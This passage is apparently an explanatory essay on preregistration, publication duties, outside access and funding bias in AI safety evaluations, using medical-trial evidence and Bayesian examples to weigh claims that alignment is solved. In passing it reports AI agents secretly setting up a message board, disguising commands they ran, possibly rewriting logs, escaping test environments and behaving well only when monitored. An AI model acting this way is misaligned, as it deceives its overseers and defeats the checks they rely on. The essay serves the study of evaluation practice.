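The seven questions were a mild form of preregistration, since METR and OpenAI agreed on them beforehand and readers can check that the report answers each one. Full preregistration would also specify in advance the main measure, the number of runs and the result that would count as a failure.

Registration matters more when developers often produce new versions of a model, because they could test several and report only the one that passed. Suppose an unsafe model has a 20 percent chance of passing a certain test by luck. If a developer tests five slightly different versions, each equally unsafe, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent. A useful registry would therefore have to list every version tested.

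Frequent model releases also make preregistration harder. Suppose reviewers need two months to approve a plan, the tests take one month, and checking the paper takes three. If work starts when a model is released and the developer replaces it after four months, the paper comes out two months after the replacement. Evaluators could save time by registering one plan and applying it to every new model. But developers would then know the test, and might train models that do well on it without being safer.

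Evaluators could commit to a plan without showing the developer their questions. Before the test, they would publish a digital fingerprint of the plan, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the document. They would release the plan itself afterward, so readers could check that nobody had altered it. A fixed plan wouldn't suit every kind of safety research, though. Nobody could have planned to look for a message board that AI agents had secretly set up, and a strict plan might have led investigators to overlook it.

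### A duty to publish

A rule that developers must publish every safety test would have to define what counts as a test. A drug trial has a clear beginning and end, and is expensive enough that companies run a limited number. AI developers can run automated tests constantly, and the exercise that led to the Hugging Face attack involved tens of thousands of agents. A registry of every run would be too long to read, but if the rule covered only major evaluations, developers could avoid publishing an embarrassing one by labeling it an informal experiment.

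Some results would also be dangerous to publish in full, such as a working method for breaking into a company. Others would reveal trade secrets. And a developer that had to publish every bad result might look for fewer of them, which would be worse than finding a problem privately and fixing it.

A more limited duty could avoid some of these problems. Developers could publish a list of their major evaluations with a one-line result for each, and let an outside reviewer see the details. The reviewer could then state whether the public version left out anything important, as METR did about OpenAI's redactions. This would work only if developers couldn't replace reviewers for being too strict.

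### Guaranteed access

Outsiders need more than transcripts to find out why a model misbehaved. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. In the Hugging Face case, outside experts could do neither for the main model. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not access it either.

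Locking up a dangerous model is a reasonable precaution, but it stops anyone from repeating the experiment. HEI's team could reanalyse air pollution data years after the original researchers collected it because the records still existed. To make that possible for AI, developers would have to keep old models, their training data and the software that ran them. They would also need a secure place for outsiders to study the models, since a stolen copy could do a lot of harm. Encrypting the model instead of deleting it at least makes later study possible.

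SFF is trying to encourage access by offering a prize of $5–20 million for starting independently supervised inspections in which frontier developers examine each other. The inspectors would look for security risks before a model's release, such as leaks or agents escaping from a test environment. A rival's engineers would understand what they were looking at and have little reason to be lenient. But developers would be more reluctant to expose their trade secrets to rivals than to anyone else, and a prize can't force them to allow inspections.

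Even investigators with guaranteed access would face a problem that HEI's team didn't, because the models may have tampered with the evidence. METR estimates that in more than 7 percent of its transcripts, an agent deliberately disguised a command it was running. The cases it found were small experiments and easy to spot. It saw no agent succeed in rewriting its logs afterwards, though it couldn't rule this out. A right to see a developer's records is much less useful if the developer can't be sure they are accurate.

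## How far should funding lower trust in a claim that alignment is solved?

If a sponsor would gain from the answer "solved", readers should trust that answer somewhat less, but they shouldn't ignore it. They should trust it even less when they can't check the work. Bad news that a sponsor reports about its own method deserves more trust than usual.

### Should funding count against a trial?

Cochrane gives its reviewers a checklist for rating the risk of bias in trials. In 2013 the Cochrane Library published editorials for and against adding the source of funding to the checklist. Lisa Bero, writing in favour, argued that industry funding is associated with biased results and that the existing items don't capture all of that bias. She wrote that her opponents were assuming that reviewers could identify every mechanism of bias and measure it perfectly.

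The statistician Jonathan Sterne argued against the change in *Why the Cochrane risk of bias tool should not include funding source* (2013). He accepted that industry-funded research has serious problems, but thought they mostly lie outside the individual trial, in unpublished studies, selectively reported outcomes and badly chosen comparisons. Leaving failed trials unpublished, for example, biases a summary of the trials without biasing the ones that were published. Companies employ skilled people who follow detailed procedures, and he saw little evidence that their trials have worse methods or more fraud.

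One of his examples was Merck's trial comparing the painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, with an older drug, naproxen. Of the 13 principal authors, 11 had financial ties to Merck and the other two worked there. Patients on rofecoxib were about five times as likely to have a heart attack. The authors suggested that naproxen might protect the heart. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004, after an estimated 80 million people had taken it.

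Someone who dismissed the trial because Merck had paid for it would have missed the warning about heart attacks, and so would someone who accepted the paper's explanation for them. Readers should have believed the heart attack result, which was unwelcome to Merck, while doubting the explanation that suited the company.

Sterne's side succeeded in keeping funding off Cochrane's risk of bias checklist. It isn't among the five kinds of bias that *The Cochrane risk of bias assessment tool 2 (RoB 2)* lists for the revised version. Sterne wanted reviewers to display funding prominently instead and treat it as a reason to search harder for missing evidence, but this approach hasn't been widely adopted. According to *User experience of applying AMSTAR 2 to appraise systematic reviews*, the vast majority of systematic reviews don't report who funded the studies they include.

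Sterne's approach makes sense in medicine, where reviewers can look for missing trials in registries and regulators' files. Alignment has no such list of tests. When reviewers have nowhere to look for missing evidence, the funder's identity is one of the few clues left, which makes Bero's argument stronger.

### How doctors respond to funding

*A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues, 2012) tested how much doctors discount industry-funded trials. Of the 503 American internists approached, 269 took part. Each doctor read three invented abstracts about three invented drugs. The researchers randomly varied the quality of the trial's methods and whether the abstract named no funder, the publicly funded NIH, or a drug company that also employed the lead author as a consultant.

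According to figures quoted by Science-Based Medicine, doctors had less confidence in a drug trial's results when the abstract disclosed company funding than when it named no funder (odds ratio 0.71, confidence interval 0.51 to 0.98). They were also less willing to prescribe the drug (odds ratio 0.68, confidence interval 0.49 to 0.94). The disclosure had about the same effect for good and bad trials.

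The quality of the methods affected confidence much more than the funding source did. Scientific American's *Can the Source of Funding for Medical Research Affect the Results* reports that strong methods multiplied the odds of a higher confidence score by five or six compared with weak ones. NIH funding roughly doubled those odds compared with company funding.

Kesselheim and colleagues worried that excessive scepticism could stop doctors from acting on good research. Jeffrey Drazen, then editor-in-chief of the New England Journal of Medicine, went further in an editorial called "Believe the Data". He argued that readers should judge a trial by its design, analysis and fairness of reporting, not by its funder.

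*Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a post on NEJM's own blog, defended the doctors' skepticism because even an eight-page article can't show every decision that might distort a trial's findings. This seems right, and it helps explain why it could be reasonable to discount good and bad trials by a similar amount.

The doctors knew the drugs were imaginary, however, and a later experiment with real abstracts had a different result. Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, showed each of 354 French general practitioners one abstract from a set of 75 industry-funded trials. Disclosing the funder and the authors' conflicts of interest lowered confidence by 0.4 points on a ten-point scale, with an interval from a fall of 1.3 to a rise of 0.4. The experiment could reliably detect only a large effect, so disclosure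 may still lower confidence modestly.

### How large should the discount be?

Suppose a reader thinks that a new alignment method is equally likely to be sound or unsound. An independent test passes 80 percent of sound methods and 20 percent of unsound ones. A test that the developer pays for is easier to pass, and passes 90 percent of sound methods and 45 percent of unsound ones. Bayes' rule gives the new odds that the method is sound:

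odds after the result = odds before × (chance of the result if sound / chance if unsound)

The odds that the method is sound start at 1 to 1. A pass on the independent test multiplies them by 0.80 / 0.20 = 4, so the reader should be 80 percent confident that the method is sound. A pass on the sponsored test multiplies them by only 0.90 / 0.45 = 2, which gives 67 percent. The table shows the same calculation for 100 sound methods and 100 unsound ones.

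| Test result | Sound methods | Unsound methods | Chance the method is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent pass | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Independent failure | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Sponsored pass | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| Sponsored failure | 10 | 55 | 15% |

A failed test is stronger evidence against a method when the sponsor reports it than when an independent tester does, because the sponsored test rarely fails a sound method. The odds that the method is unsound are 5.5 to 1 after a sponsored failure and 4 to 1 after an independent one.

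The same reasoning applies to a philanthropy that expects danger. Suppose its test passes 55 percent of sound methods and 10 percent of unsound ones. A reader who is 50 percent confident that a method is sound should drop only to 33 percent if it fails, but rise to 85 percent if it passes.

These numbers are invented, but the gap between the first two tests is about the size of the one in drug research. The sponsored test passes 135 of the 200 methods and the independent test passes 100, a ratio of 1.35. That ratio alone doesn't determine how much to discount a sponsored pass. If all 35 extra passes went to unsound methods, a sponsored pass would justify only 59 percent confidence that a method is sound. If 20 went to sound methods and 15 to unsound ones, it would justify 74 percent. And if sponsors pass more often only because they test better methods, their passes need no discount.

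Hiding failed tests can weaken the evidence as much as using an easier test. Suppose a developer runs the independent test up to three times, with errors in each run unrelated to those in the others, and publishes only a pass. A sound method will pass at least once 99 percent of the time (1 − 0.2³), and an unsound one 49 percent of the time (1 − 0.8³). The published pass then justifies 67 percent confidence that the method is sound, the same as a pass on the easier test.

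The starting probability matters too. A reader who gives a claim that alignment is solved only a 10 percent chance should move to 31 percent after a pass on an independent test, and to 18 percent after a pass on a sponsored one. Neither result alone should convince this reader.

According to the calculation, readers should treat a sponsor's good and bad news differently, but they don't seem to. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019) gave 395 Dutch psychiatrists one of four abstracts about an invented drug, with a positive or negative result and with or without industry funding. The psychiatrists rated negative results 0.81 points more credible on a ten-point scale. Disclosing the funding had no clear effect, and there was no sign that it made them more suspicious of positive results in particular, even though they strongly agreed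 that companies can influence results (8 out of 10 on average).

### When agreement adds little

A developer might answer doubts about one test by pointing to 20 studies with the same conclusion. If each were a sponsored pass from the example and their errors were independent, the odds would be 2²⁰ to 1, or about a million to one. But studies often share errors, for example because they use the same test questions, the same few models, or the same tools for examining a model's inner workings.

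If r is the correlation between the errors of any two studies, the average of n studies is only as precise as the average of this many independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With a correlation of 0.3, 20 studies count as about 3 independent ones (20 / 6.7). A thousand would count as only 3.3, because the effective number can't exceed 1 divided by the correlation. The formula was designed for averages, so applying it to passes and failures is rough, but three sponsored passes would give odds of 8 to 1, or 89 percent, which is good evidence but far short of a million to one.

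A bias that affects every study in the same way doesn't shrink as more studies are added. If every test exaggerates a model's safety by 5 points, the average is 5 points too high whether there are 20 tests or 2,000. This could happen if a model identified every test as a test and misbehaved only when it detected no monitoring.

Agreement among experts has the same weakness. In *When is consensus knowledge based* (2013), the philosopher Boaz Miller argues that we can infer knowledge from a consensus only when knowledge is the best explanation for it. Researchers may instead agree because they share a bias or because a united front is useful. One of his examples is a 1956 report on atomic radiation, in which leading geneticists hid major disagreements about safe levels, partly because they worried that physicists would otherwise take over the subject.

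Miller requires researchers to share standards of evidence, so that they are agreeing about the same thing. Agreement that "alignment is solved" could easily fail this condition if one group meant that today's models follow instructions and another meant that far more capable models would too. He also requires several kinds of evidence that seem to agree. In alignment, these might include attempts to provoke bad behaviour, analysis of a model's inner workings, and records of how it behaves in real use.

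Miller's remaining condition is that the people who agree are socially diverse. Having different funders can help meet it, because money becomes a less plausible explanation for the agreement. Miller discusses the philosopher Aviezer Tucker's comparison between consensus and a controlled experiment. If the people who agree have no interest or bias in common, neither can easily explain their agreement. By this reasoning, five developers that all want to sell AI models add less diversity than one developer and one philanthropy that fears AI.

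With the invented tests, two passes on developers' tests would justify 80 percent confidence if the tests' errors were independent, while one pass on a developer's test and one on the worried philanthropy's test would justify 92 percent.

Funders with different interests can still make the same mistake. Miller takes seriously Miriam Solomon's argument that unrelated biases can add up to an unjustified consensus. For example, a developer might favor the claim that alignment is solved because it wants to release its model, while a philanthropy might favor it because it wants credit for the method it funded. Diverse funders also don't help much if the researchers they support all rely on the same faulty test.

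### Is this an ad hominem argument?

An ad hominem argument attacks a person instead of answering what they said. Science-Based Medicine complains about one such argument, the "pharma shill gambit", in which promoters of alternative medicine dismiss doctors' criticisms by accusing them of working for drug companies. The complaint is fair, because if a doctor points out that an acupuncture trial had no control group, the doctor's income doesn't affect whether that is true.

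When readers have to take part of a developer's report on trust, funding is relevant to how far they should rely on it. A court may likewise consider whether a witness was paid, because the jury can't go back and watch the event.

Readers should therefore discount a sponsored claim less when they can check more of the work behind it. A mathematical proof needs almost no discount once other mathematicians have verified it, although readers still have to ask whether its assumptions describe real AI systems. A test on a model that anyone can download needs a smaller discount than a summary of private tests. Readers should also avoid counting the same fault twice. If they have already marked down a study for using an easy test, they shouldn't mark it down again because the sponsor probably chose an easy test.

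A developer's funding of research does not show that the resulting claim is false. In the example, a sponsored pass still raises confidence from 50 to 67 percent. It would be unfair to discount developers' good news but accept every alarming result from philanthropies that expect danger.

### Questions to ask about the claim

- What does "solved" mean here? A claim about one model in ordinary use needs much less evidence than a claim about all future systems.
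- Who provided the money, salaries, computing and access to the model, and what would they have lost if the answer had been "unsolved"?
- Could any of them have stopped publication, removed findings or refused to work with the researchers again?
- How many tests did the researchers start, and on how many versions of the model? Without a complete list, readers should assume that they may be seeing the best of several attempts.
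- How often does an unsound method pass? Researchers could estimate this by deliberately building models with hidden faults and giving them the same tests. A pass means little if most of the faulty models pass too.
- Which mistakes could all the supporting studies have in common? Twenty papers that rely on one set of test questions may be little better than one.
- Has anyone who would have preferred the opposite answer repeated the main tests, with enough access to find a serious fault?
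- What result would have made the developer say that alignment wasn't solved, and did it name that result before testing began?
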